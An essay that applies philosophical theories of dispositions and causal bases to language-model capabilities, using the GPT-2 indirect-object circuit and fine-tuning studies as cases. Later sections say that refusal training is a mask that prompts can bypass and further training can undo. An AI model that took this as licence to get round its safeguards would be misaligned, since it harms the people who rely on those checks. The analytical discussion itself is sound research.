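# Capabilities as dispositions and the categorical bases that ground them

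## Dispositions, bases and circuits

When we say that a language model can do something, we mean that it would do it given the right input. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. Standard examples are the fragility of glass and the solubility of sugar. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how a disposition relates to the structure that produces its effects, such as the bonds between the molecules of the glass. The same disagreement now arises over neural networks, because researchers have begun to find the structures behind some of the networks' capabilities.

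GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the network's attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. If their account is correct, one could say that they found out what the ability is, much as chemists found out what water is. One could also say that they found what produces the ability in GPT-2 small, and that a network with quite different parts might have the same ability. The experiments don't obviously decide between these descriptions. The choice depends on what a disposition is and how it relates to whatever underlies it.

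### Stimulus, manifestation and base

Crane (1995), in his *Introduction* to a book-length debate about dispositions, gives a preliminary definition on which anything that has a disposition would change, or would change something else, under certain conditions. The triggering condition is called the stimulus, and the response is called the manifestation. For solubility, the stimulus is contact with water and the manifestation is dissolving. A thing can have a disposition that it never manifests. For example, a sugar lump that burns up before it touches water was still soluble. Crane repeats D. H. Mellor's example of engineers at a nuclear power station, who take precautions because the fuel is disposed to explode in circumstances that the precautions prevent. It would be absurd to think that the precautions have no basis until one of them fails. Similarly, GPT-2 small could complete sentences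 about Mary and John before anyone had prompted it with one.

Ordinary words for dispositions don't specify exactly which stimuli and manifestations count. A blow is surely a stimulus for fragility, but it is less clear whether twisting or shaking is, or whether a clean break is as good a manifestation as shattering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) therefore distinguishes conventional dispositions, such as fragility, from canonical ones, whose names state the stimulus and the manifestation ("the disposition to break in response to a blow"). A claim about what a model can do also needs to specify the task, the conditions and what counts as success.

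Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks, relying on four marks of a disposition from the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick. GPT-2 small's ability with names has all four. It has a characteristic manifestation (a higher score for "Mary" than for "John") and specific triggering circumstances (a sentence that mentions two people and then repeats one of them, in this case John). A conditional is typically true of the network: if someone gave it such a sentence, it would favour the name that occurs once. The ability can also be named in the canonical form, as the disposition to favour that name in response to such a sentence. The conditional is only typically true because something can block a disposition's manifestation (a mask) or remove the disposition just as the stimulus arrives (a fink). Barack and Jaegle add that a disposition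 to perform a task requires some minimum of success, so a rock does not count as a very bad tennis player.

Dispositions contrast with categorical properties, such as shape or molecular structure, whose definitions don't mention what their bearers would do. The line between them is hard to draw. Mellor pointed out that a triangular thing satisfies a conditional too: if someone counted its corners correctly, the answer would be three. Crane makes the same point with mass, which in Newton's mechanics determines how a body would accelerate under a given force, and concludes that conditionals alone do not separate the two sorts of property. Some philosophers dispute the triangle example because a thing could be triangular even if a sorcerer would change its shape whenever somebody began to count.

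When a fragile glass breaks, something about the glass helps to cause the breaking, and this is the causal base of its fragility. *Three Theses about Dispositions* (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson 1982) gives the usual definition. It defines the base, which it calls the "causal basis", as the property or complex of properties that, together with the characteristic stimulus, is "a causally operative sufficient condition" for the characteristic manifestation. "Sufficient" means that, given the laws of nature, anything that has the property and undergoes the stimulus must show the manifestation. "Causally operative" means that the property helps to cause the manifestation and does not merely guarantee it.

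That requirement applies to what Prior, Pargetter and Jackson call surefire dispositions. For probabilistic dispositions, they require only that the base be causally sufficient for the relevant chance of the manifestation. This weaker requirement is useful for language models because a network like GPT-2 small computes a probability for every possible next word, and a separate step, often random, then picks one. If the manifestation is the appearance of "Mary" on the screen, the base need only determine how likely "Mary" is.

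The 1982 definition does not require the base to be categorical. The base of a mattress's springiness, for example, might be the springiness of its coils, which is also a disposition. Bauer, in *Four Theories of Pure Dispositions*, cites Prior, Pargetter and Jackson for the stronger theory that every disposition needs a base of categorical properties. They may well have believed this, but it is not part of the definition, and on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading the question remains open. So a component of a network could be a base even if the only informative way to describe it were to say what it would do.

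### Inside a language model

A language model such as GPT-2 small splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It revises these lists in stages, called layers, and computes its prediction from the last list. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the input. The activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights and a particular input. GPT-2 small keeps its ability while nobody is using it, so a base that is present all along must lie in the weights and their arrangement. The activations are part of the process that leads from the stimulus to the manifestation.

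The running list of numbers at each token's position is the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer contains 12 attention heads and a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP works on each position separately. An attention head carries information between positions, and it does so in two parts. One part of its weights determines how much the head attends to each position in the text so far, which is to say how much weight that position gets. Another part determines what the head copies from there and adds to the residual stream at the current position. If $x_i$ is the residual stream on entry to layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}(x_i)$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer, then after the heads have run the stream is

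$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

Because the outputs are added together, one can remove or replace a single head's contribution and leave the others in place. At the last position, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities.

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. The simplest way to test such a claim by intervention is ablation, which removes or neutralises a component's contribution to see what the network does without it. Wang and colleagues found that setting a component's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual output. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences, removing the information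 that varies across those sentences while keeping what is constant.

The choice of reference sentences therefore decides what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Paul and Anna went to the shop, Ruth gave a drink to". If they had used sentences like the one about Mary and John, every sentence would have repeated a name, so the ablation would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

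In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs a network on two inputs, such as sentences, stores a component's activation from the second, and reruns the first with the stored activation in place of the original. If the prediction changes, the component carries information that differs between the two inputs and that the network uses. Ablation shows that a component matters, and a well-chosen pair of inputs can also show what it matters for. Wang and colleagues call the procedure patching. Their refinement, path patching, measures one head's direct effect on a chosen destination by holding all the other heads in between at their original activations, which excludes effects that pass through them. According to the Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, researchers mostly applied such methods to individual components until 2022, when a few groups began to trace whole circuits from input to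 output.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification. In the example, John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. They built their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names from a list of 100 and places and objects from short lists of common words. They measured success mainly by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference that large makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The network favoured the right name 99.3% of the time.

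Three steps are enough to solve the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the main classes of head in their circuit correspond to these steps.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". They write into the residual stream a signal that this name has occurred before, together with its position. Another group, the induction heads, supplies the same signal by a longer route, with help from heads that attend to the previous token.
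2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring the signal forward. Their output reduces the attention that the next class of heads gives to either "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at the final word, attend to the names earlier in the sentence and copy whatever they attend to. With "John" suppressed, most of the attention on names falls on "Mary", and the score for "Mary" goes up.

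The analysis went in the opposite direction, from the output back. Path patching showed that three heads in the late layers, the name-movers, directly pushed the score towards the right name. On average, they gave 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object. To test whether these heads copy names in general, representations of names were passed through the part of each head's weights that determines what it copies. The same name came out among the top five candidates in over 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. The next round of path patching identified four heads that alter where the name-movers attend, called the S-inhibition heads.

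Interchange interventions can show what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. The signal might be the name to avoid ("John") or the position to avoid (that of the first "John"). Wang and colleagues built sentences that changed one of these and kept the other, and patched in the S-inhibition heads' activations from them. When they kept the position and replaced "John" with a random name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the name and switched the position, it fell to −0.99, so the network favoured "John". Switching both gave −3.16, almost the reverse of normal behaviour. The sum $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$ approximates all the results well, where $S_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the switched one, and $S_{tok}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or switched name. Both signals affect the output, but position has more than twice the effect.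 Ablation could not have shown this, because it would have removed both signals together.

The full circuit has 26 of the network's 144 heads. Besides the classes above, it includes two heads that lower the right answer's logit and some backup heads that take over when an experimenter ablates the name-movers. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of its normal value, so the circuit retained 87% of the network's performance. They also used the circuit to predict where the ability would fail. If the network relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something, the network favoured the wrong name 23% of the time. In a control with an extra mention of John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the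 time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

One gap in the account bears directly on the 1982 definition. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs in these experiments, and in a separate test, when they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the network could not do the task. The 26 heads are therefore not sufficient by themselves, even with the stimulus, though they are nearly sufficient when the rest of the network is working. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal changed the logit difference by very different amounts in the circuit and in the whole network, up to 3.09 apart, so the circuit omits something that the network can use.

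How good GPT-2 small is at the task depends on what one counts as the manifestation. It ranks the indirect object ("Mary") above the subject ("John") in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) finds that the network ranks the indirect object above the subject only 57% of the time, and concludes that it does not solve the task. Xu chose words that are single tokens for three larger models, not for GPT-2, which may partly explain the lower figure. For GPT-2 small, the result from 100,000 sentences is the better guide. Xu's main finding concerns the larger models, which differ in the kind of head that matters most for the task.

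### Types, tokens and realisation

In philosophy, a type is a kind and a token is a particular instance of it, so "token" here does not mean a piece of text. The word "letter" contains six letter tokens but only four letter types, because "t" and "e" each occur twice. Two copies of GPT-2 small on two computers contain two tokens of a single type, the indirect-object circuit. The property of fragility is likewise a type, and the fragility of a particular glass is a token of it.

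The other term is "realise". Some properties consist in having some property or other that plays a certain causal role. In Crane's example, a sleeping pill is soporific because it has some chemical property that causes sleep. Being soporific is then a higher-order property, and the chemical property realises it, which means that it plays that causal role in this pill.

There are three main views of how a disposition relates to its base. David Armstrong defended type identity, the view that a disposition is the same property as its base. Stephen Mumford defended token identity, the view that each instance of a disposition is an instance of some base, though the base may differ in kind from case to case. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson defended the higher-order theory, the view that a disposition is the property of having some base or other that plays a given causal role.

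Suppose the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is the base of the model's ability with names. If type identity is true, the circuit is the ability itself. If token identity is true, the circuit is this network's instance of the ability, and another network's instance may be of a different kind. On the higher-order theory, the circuit realises the ability in GPT-2 small, but the ability is a further property that a network with none of these heads could share.

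## What must be true of a model that has a capability

Type identity, token identity and the higher-order theory are views about what a disposition is. Before choosing between them, one can ask when a thing has a given disposition at all. The traditional answer is a conditional: a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a model can add if it would give the right sum when asked. In general form, this is the simple conditional analysis:

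> x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C.

In the analysis, C is the stimulus and M is the manifestation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed it. The analysis doesn't mention a base. If it were correct, a complete list of what a model would output for every possible prompt would settle all questions about its capabilities, and nobody would need to look at the weights.

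### Finks, masks and mimics

The philosopher C. B. Martin devised the best-known counterexample, a machine he called the electro-fink. Suppose that a wire counts as live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Someone attaches a dead wire to a machine that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that the dead wire is live. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor comes near. Then the wire is live, although current would not flow if a conductor touched it.

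*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) argues that the machine need not react instantly. If the manifestation were any flow of current, a machine that took time to react would let some current flow first, and the conditional would be true after all. Lewis therefore chooses a manifestation that takes time, such as a current that lasts long enough to electrocute someone. An ordinary fast circuit-breaker can then replace the machine, because it interrupts the process part-way.

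A mask blocks a disposition's manifestation without removing the disposition. A fragile glass inside packing material would not break if someone struck it, but the packing hasn't changed the glass itself. A mimic produces the manifestation without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a character called the Hater of Styrofoam hears it, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if someone struck it, yet it doesn't seem fragile.

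Masks and mimics also occur with language models. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) discusses an imaginary content filter that catches every harmful output before the user sees it. The filter masks the model's ability to produce such outputs but doesn't remove it. In another of the paper's examples, a model is told to answer "57" to anything and is then asked for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer but need not have added anything, so the instruction mimics the ability to add.

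Finks are harder to find, because no prompt can add or remove a base that lies in the weights. A developer could build one, for instance a program that overwrote some of the weights as soon as a request about explosives arrived, but people who test models mostly have to worry about masks and mimics.

### Lewis's repair

Lewis starts from the thought that the dead wire lacks something that live wires have, and that Martin's machine supplies it too late to count. His analysis comes to this:

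> Something x is disposed at time t to M when C if and only if x has an intrinsic property B at t that meets the following condition. For some later time t′, if C happened to x at t and x kept B until t′, then C and x's having B would together cause x to M, and this cause would be complete with respect to x's intrinsic properties.

On Lewis's analysis, a thing can have a disposition only if it has a causal base for it. Lewis accepts Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's argument that every disposition has such a base, and he sets aside any exceptions. He leaves open whether the disposition is the base itself or the higher-order property of having some such base, and he allows different fragile things to have different bases.

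Finks are no longer a problem, because the condition concerns what would happen if the thing kept B. A live wire with a circuit-breaker has a suitable property (its free electrons, say), and current would flow if a conductor touched the wire and the wire kept that property. So the wire counts as live, even though it would in fact lose the property when touched. The dead wire attached to Martin's machine has no such property before a conductor touches it, so it isn't live.

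B must be intrinsic, meaning it belongs to the thing itself and not to its surroundings. Lewis's example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition responsible is the brother's. Similarly, a model does not have a disposition to add just because it passes sums to a separate calculator, although the combined system may have one.

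B must also help to cause the manifestation. Otherwise, a sturdy glass that would become fragile the moment someone struck it would already count as fragile, with its colour as the base, because it would break if someone struck it and it kept its colour. The cause must also be complete, for a reason Lewis credits to Martin. A glass might have B, which is only part of a base for fragility, and gain the rest, B′, when someone strikes it. B would then help to cause the breaking, but the unstruck glass isn't fragile, because it lacks B′.

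On the simple analysis, a model's capability consists entirely of facts about what it would output, whereas on Lewis's, those facts are evidence that the model has some property that would produce those outputs. On Lewis's analysis, then, anyone who claims that a model has a capability is committed to its having such a property. One can know that the property exists without knowing what it is, just as people knew that glass was fragile before they knew about molecular bonds.

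Masks remain a problem. If someone struck the packed glass, it would keep its molecular structure but still not break, so the structure doesn't meet Lewis's condition. Keeping B fixed doesn't help, because the packing doesn't remove B. Lewis replies that we have described the stimulus too loosely. A poison is a substance disposed to cause death if someone ingests it without its antidote, and likewise the glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it without its packing.

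The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply fits badly with Lewis's own argument against the simple analysis. Lewis imagined a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will cast a spell to save it if anyone strikes it. He held that this glass is disposed to break when struck because it is an exact duplicate of unprotected glasses, which plainly have that disposition. But the packed glass is an exact duplicate of unprotected glasses too. Busck Gundersen (2017) assesses several defences and concludes that none saves Lewis's analysis, because some fail and the others risk making his amendments redundant. If we can add "without packing" to the stimulus, we could equally add "without finks" and keep the simple analysis. The philosopher Sungho Choi proposes roughly this.

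The styrofoam dish is also a problem for Lewis's account, because the microstructure that gives the dish its distinctive sound would help to cause its breaking. He answers that fragility may be a disposition to break by a certain direct and standard process, which does not involve the Hater. Some dispositions do not require a particular process. For example, we call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by disabling the body's defences so that other infections can do the damage. It is unclear whether "can add" is like "fragile" or "lethal" in this respect. If adding requires a standard process, a model that looks up memorised sums cannot add, however often it is right.

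### Counting cases

Making the stimulus more precise leads to what Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, call the problem of Achilles' heels. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, recounts their example of a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. If we specify the stimulus for fragility as a drop of exactly that kind, the block wrongly counts as fragile. A crystal glass might survive that drop but break from any other, and it would then wrongly count as not fragile.

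On Manley and Wasserman's analysis, a thing has a disposition exactly when it would show the manifestation in a "suitable proportion" of cases, where each case is one specific way for the stimulus to occur. This replaces the idea that each disposition goes with one conditional. The crystal glass is fragile because it breaks in enough cases, unlike the concrete block. Packing affects only some of the cases in which people strike glasses, so it doesn't stop a glass from being fragile. The analysis also explains how one thing can be more fragile than another, which a single conditional can't do because it is simply true or false. Context helps to settle which proportion is suitable. For example, a man might be disposed to become violent in the evening even if he does so on only a third of evenings.

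An invented example shows how much depends on the counting. Suppose that two models face the same addition task in 1,000 phrasings, of which 500 use digits ("23 + 34 =") and 500 are short stories about apples or bus passengers. Model 1 would answer correctly in 475 of the digit phrasings (95%) and 200 of the stories (40%). Model 2 would answer correctly in 375 of the digit phrasings (75%) and 450 of the stories (90%). Suppose too that a model needs a score of 80% to count as able to add. If $w$ is the share of the total weight that we give to digit phrasings, the scores are

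$$s_1 = 0.95w + 0.40(1-w), \qquad s_2 = 0.75w + 0.90(1-w).$$

| Weight on digits | Score of model 1 | Score of model 2 | Able to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56.5% | 85.5% | Model 2 only |
| 50% | 67.5% | 82.5% | Model 2 only |
| 70% | 78.5% | 79.5% | Neither |
| 90% | 89.5% | 76.5% | Model 1 only |

Neither model changes from row to row. Model 1 passes if digits have at least 73% of the weight, and model 2 passes if they have at most about 67%. The models' intended use may favour one weighting, since a spreadsheet contains few stories and a primary-school tutor will see many. We can also describe the task more narrowly. Model 1 can add numbers written in digits, and this is true on every weighting in the table.

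The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is hard to assign weights to cases in a principled way, and harder still to compare proportions when there are infinitely many cases. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it has only finitely many possible inputs. This makes the second difficulty less serious, but choosing the weights is just as hard.

Vetter considers an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however one drops it. It is never strictly true that the object would break, because it might not, so its score is zero even though it is plainly fragile. To fix this, she makes each case specific enough to include the outcome, then counts the cases in which the object breaks. The same problem arises for a language model that picks its words at random. If the model has a 99% chance of answering correctly however a question is phrased, an evaluator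 should count correct answers over many samples, not phrasings in which success is certain.

Vetter also doubts that anyone can give "suitable" a general meaning. In her example, a fragile thing might break in 70% of the cases in which someone drops it but in less than 1% of all situations, because it spends most of its time safely in a cupboard. We have to count all situations for dispositions that have no particular stimulus, such as talkativeness, because a talkative person talks when happy or sad, alone or in company. The suitable proportion could therefore lie almost anywhere between 0 and 100%.

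She suggests leaving out the stimulus. Fragility would then be simply the disposition to break, and a thing would have it if it broke in a low but non-negligible proportion of all cases. In later work, she treats dispositions as a kind of possibility, best expressed as "x can M".

This suits the way people talk about models, since "can add" and "can write malware" name only a manifestation. But it is hard to define success at addition without mentioning a question. The output "57" is correct if someone asked for 23 plus 34, but not if they asked for 23 plus 35. The manifestation has to be answering a sum correctly, so describing it still requires mentioning the stimulus.

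A low threshold also makes it harder to exclude luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of a theorem. Vetter can reply that the chance is negligible, but a capable model's chance of finding a difficult proof may also be small.

### When a model tries

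Harding and Sharadin offer an analysis designed for machine learning. They identify a model with its weights and architecture and treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the program that splits text into tokens and the procedure that picks the output. An evaluator also needs a set of queries, such as pairs of numbers, and a criterion of success. Many different prompts can present the same pair of numbers, so a query is not the same as an input.

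One view, said to be the usual one among researchers, is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds in some background conditions. An objection is that it might succeed by coincidence. For example, a man called Kevin might reliably separate Ming vases from forgeries, but only because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. Something similar happened with the language model BERT, which did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. Three simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises, would have produced largely the same success. When researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave wrong answers, BERT did worse.

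Their conditional analysis of model abilities is meant to exclude such cases. A model is able to do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, the following is reliably true across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, the model succeeds. They call this directedness "trying", though it needn't involve a will or an intention.

They propose a two-part behavioural test for trying. The output must change when the query changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when only irrelevant features of the input change. A model that is trying to add gives 57 for "23 + 34", gives something else when 24 replaces 23, and still gives 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question fails the test because its answer doesn't change with the numbers. A model instructed to output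 a random number between 50 and 60 fails because rewording the question can change its answer. The evaluator discards outputs that fail and checks whether the rest are reliably correct, then repeats the procedure in other background conditions.

The behavioural test has a weakness. A model trained to give every sum one too high would answer 58 to "23 + 34" and 59 to "24 + 34", however the questions were worded. It would pass both parts of the test for trying to add, but its answers would always be wrong, so the procedure would count it as unable to add. Yet a natural explanation of its answers is that it adds correctly and then adds one. Harding and Sharadin's definition can allow for this, because it refers to the best explanation rather than the test. They accept that behaviour alone may not settle which explanation is best, and that one may have to intervene on the model's internal states.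 So their analysis, like Lewis's, can require facts about what is inside the network.

Since prompts are background conditions, a better prompt can reveal a capability but cannot create one. Harding and Sharadin distinguish two ways prompts help. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question, which gets the model to try the intended task instead of another. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps, which makes success more likely when it tries.

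A prompt could contain a complete lesson in a notation invented yesterday. If the model then used the notation correctly, this treatment of prompts would seem to commit Harding and Sharadin to the odd claim that it could do so all along, because its weights haven't changed. It is more accurate to say that the model was always disposed to use the notation when given the lesson, but not without it.

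Harding and Sharadin's account is most useful for models that refuse requests. Developers often train models to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly affects whether a model tries to do something harmful, not whether it would succeed if it tried. They point out that this training makes few changes to the weights compared with earlier training, that further training easily undoes it, and that suitable prompts bypass it.

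On the proportion analysis, it is harder to say that a model trained to refuse keeps its capability. A glass is surrounded by packing in only some of the possible cases, but the model's refusal training is present in all of them. If the model refuses under 99% of phrasings, it can succeed under at most 1%. To count the capability as present, an evaluator would have to set the suitable proportion very low. That may be reasonable where the danger is great, and Harding and Sharadin remark that for some harmful capabilities a single situation might be enough to cause concern.

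They also describe a case that threatens their own analysis. Suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could make the model try to produce hate speech. We would want to say it had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest borrowing an amendment from work on human abilities. On the amended analysis, the model has the ability only if some action is practically available to it, meaning roughly that it is likely to perform that action, and it would produce hate speech if it tried to perform it.

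For Lewis's analysis, the same case raises the question of whether one property of the weights can mask a base that also lies in the weights. Choi argues that an object's dispositions cannot have finks or masks inside the object. On his view, a glass is not fragile if it has an inner feature that would destroy its brittle structure at the first blow. Several philosophers disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If Choi is right, perfect refusal training would remove the capability even if it left the old base intact.

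### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Harding and Sharadin hold that it produces a new model, because it changes the weights. If the new model can do something, it does not follow that the old one could. Otherwise, having a capability would be no different from being able to acquire it, and an untrained network could already do everything that training would enable it to do. Training affects such a network much as Martin's machine affects the dead wire, by supplying a base that was not there before. On Lewis's analysis, the untrained network lacks the capability because it has no suitable B.

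There are several ways fine-tuning can make a model succeed where it used to fail. The base may already have been complete, but blocked by something else in the weights, such as a trained refusal. In that case the fine-tuning removed a mask, provided that Choi is wrong about masks inside the thing itself. The fine-tuning may instead have created a base where there was none. Or most of the base may have been there with a part missing, as with the glass that has B but not B′. In that case, on Lewis's analysis, the old model lacked the capability, however little the fine-tuning added.

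This last possibility weakens Harding and Sharadin's suggestion that if very little fine-tuning is enough to produce a capability, this is indirect evidence that the old model already had it. The small amount of fine-tuning is certainly evidence that much of the base was in place. But the old model may still have lacked the capability, just as a lamp with a small gap in its wire can't light, even if the gap is easy to close. A prompt that gets the old model to succeed is better evidence, because prompting doesn't change the weights.

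*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), by Samyak Jain and colleagues, looked inside networks for the changes made by fine-tuning on artificial tasks. According to *TuCo* (2025), fine-tuning in these experiments formed "wrappers" on top of capabilities from the original training. The wrappers usually occupied a small part of the network, and more fine-tuning easily removed them.

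If a capability seems to vanish after fine-tuning but returns when the wrapper is removed, its base probably survived and the wrapper was a mask. The finding is more ambiguous when a wrapper enables a new capability, because the wrapper might direct the network to a complete base or might itself be the missing part of the base. Artificial tasks may also separate into a wrapper and a core more neatly than the tasks people give large language models.

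*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studies fine-tuning with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at once. The experimenters used the same autoencoders before and after fine-tuning, so they could attribute any change in the features to the fine-tuning. Across a varied set of tasks, the overall geometry of the activations stayed much the same, but the features changed substantially. Unlike the other tasks, safety training caused most of its disruption in earlier layers, where interpretable features switched on or off. Features related to computer code changed on every task, including those unrelated to programming.

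These results make it hard to believe that fine-tuning only adds a wrapper and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, but they don't show that it builds new bases. A feature might stop activating because fine-tuning destroyed the mechanism that produced it, or because an earlier part of the network no longer triggers that mechanism. The pattern in safety training is consistent with a mask, since a switch in an early layer can affect every layer after it. One way to find out would be to restore the old features' activity in the fine-tuned model and see whether the capability returns.

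Other recent papers lean towards the view that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it has. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the dominant hypothesis as the view that fine-tuning mainly elicits capabilities from the original training. Its evidence includes findings that about 1,000 examples can be enough and that the changes mostly affect stylistic words. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) cites studies of models that got worse at other tasks after fine-tuning. Those studies attribute the decline to conflicts over which mechanism an input activates rather than to the destruction of the mechanisms.

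Much of the evidence about small samples and style comes from teaching models to respond in a format that users like. It provides little information about long training on unfamiliar material, which might well create new bases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions that distinguish teaching a model a new capability from eliciting one it already has, which researchers could use to investigate individual cases.

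One can also doubt that a capability is anything inside the model. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) considers this doubt in discussing construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. On what the paper calls the causal account, a test can measure a capability only if the capability really exists. The paper finds this too demanding for language models and prefers a nomological account, on which a capability gets its meaning from its place in a network of lawful relations with other capabilities and with test results.

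The paper allows that defenders of the causal account might use interpretability research to argue that identifiable components realise a model's capabilities. They might also identify a capability with the corresponding behaviour. Masks and mimics count against this, because a model can have a capability that it doesn't display (a mask) and can display success without the capability (a mimic). Another option is Lewis's analysis, on which a capability requires a base, but one can have good reason to think that a model has some base for its success without identifying any of the components involved.

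## The theory that a disposition is its base

Lewis's analysis requires a capable model to have some property that would produce its successes, but leaves open whether the capability is that property. According to type identity, the two are the same, so fragility in glass is a certain kind of bonding between molecules, and GPT-2 small's ability with names is a certain arrangement of weights. "Fragility" and "molecular bonding" can differ in meaning and still refer to one property, just as "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to one substance.

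The theory makes it easy to see how dispositions can cause things. We say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and also that it broke because of its molecular bonding. If fragility is the bonding, both explanations refer to the same cause.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong first argued in this way about the mind. As Crane reconstructs the argument, a mental state is by definition a state that tends to bring about certain behaviour, and science shows that the state in question is a state of the brain, so the mental state is a brain state. The general version runs as follows:

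1. A disposition is, by definition, the property that plays a certain causal role. Brittleness, for instance, is the property that causes things to break when struck.
2. Investigation shows that a certain base plays this role.
3. Therefore, the disposition is that base.

A detective might reason similarly. The burglar is by definition the person who broke in, the fingerprints show that the gardener broke in, and so the gardener is the burglar. The first premise follows from the meaning of "burglar", but the second needs evidence. For GPT-2 small, the role is to raise the score of "Mary" above that of "John" when the sentence calls for it, and the evidence for what fills that role is of the kind Wang and colleagues collected.

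Prior, Pargetter and Jackson object that a thing could have the base without the disposition. Suppose bonding α is the base of fragility, but some object with α also has an internal structure that overrides its effect, so the object doesn't break. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, gives two replies. The extra structure may simply mask the object's fragility, as packing inside the glass does. Or, if the object really isn't fragile, α was never the whole base, because a base must be sufficient for the manifestation when the stimulus occurs. Similarly, the 26 heads in GPT-2 small aren't the whole base of the ability, because they can't do the task without the MLPs. A defender of type identity should conclude that the ability is a larger structure than those heads.

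The first premise is more controversial. Supporters of the higher-order theory agree that brittleness involves a causal role, but they define it as the property of *having* some property that plays the role. On that definition, the argument fails. The ordinary meaning of "brittle" doesn't obviously favour either definition, so Armstrong needs another reason to prefer his own.

Armstrong argues for this theory from the principle that if a statement is true, something in the world must make it true. If a fragile glass never breaks, its breaking can't be what makes it true that the glass is fragile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong also objects to properties that by their nature point to events that don't exist, as an irreducible fragility would. The molecular structure, by contrast, is wholly present in the unbroken glass, and together with the laws of nature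 it determines what would happen if the glass were struck. Armstrong concludes that no further property is needed to account for the glass's fragility.

One can accept this account of what makes the statement true and still deny that the disposition is its base. Having a particular niece may make it true that a woman is an aunt, but being an aunt isn't the same property as having that niece, since other aunts have other nieces and nephews. Similarly, a circuit could make it true that GPT-2 small has an ability without being identical to that ability.

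### Same causal role, same property

There is another argument for type identity, which doesn't rely on how we define dispositions. It starts from a principle associated with Sydney Shoemaker. Chakravartty (2003), in *The Dispositional Essentialist View of Properties and Laws*, gives the general idea as the claim that there is nothing more to a causal property than the dispositions it confers. The total causal role of a property is everything that having it would contribute to, in any circumstances. The causal identity principle is then:

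> P and Q are the same property if and only if they give the things that have them the same total causal role.

The argument for this theory relies on the principle that properties are identical if and only if they have the same effects in all circumstances. By this principle, being water and being H2O are one property, while being flammable and being cube-shaped are two. Elasticity makes a rubber band return to its shape after someone stretches it, and so does the band's structure of long polymer chains. If elasticity and that structure have the same effects in all circumstances, the principle implies that they are one property.

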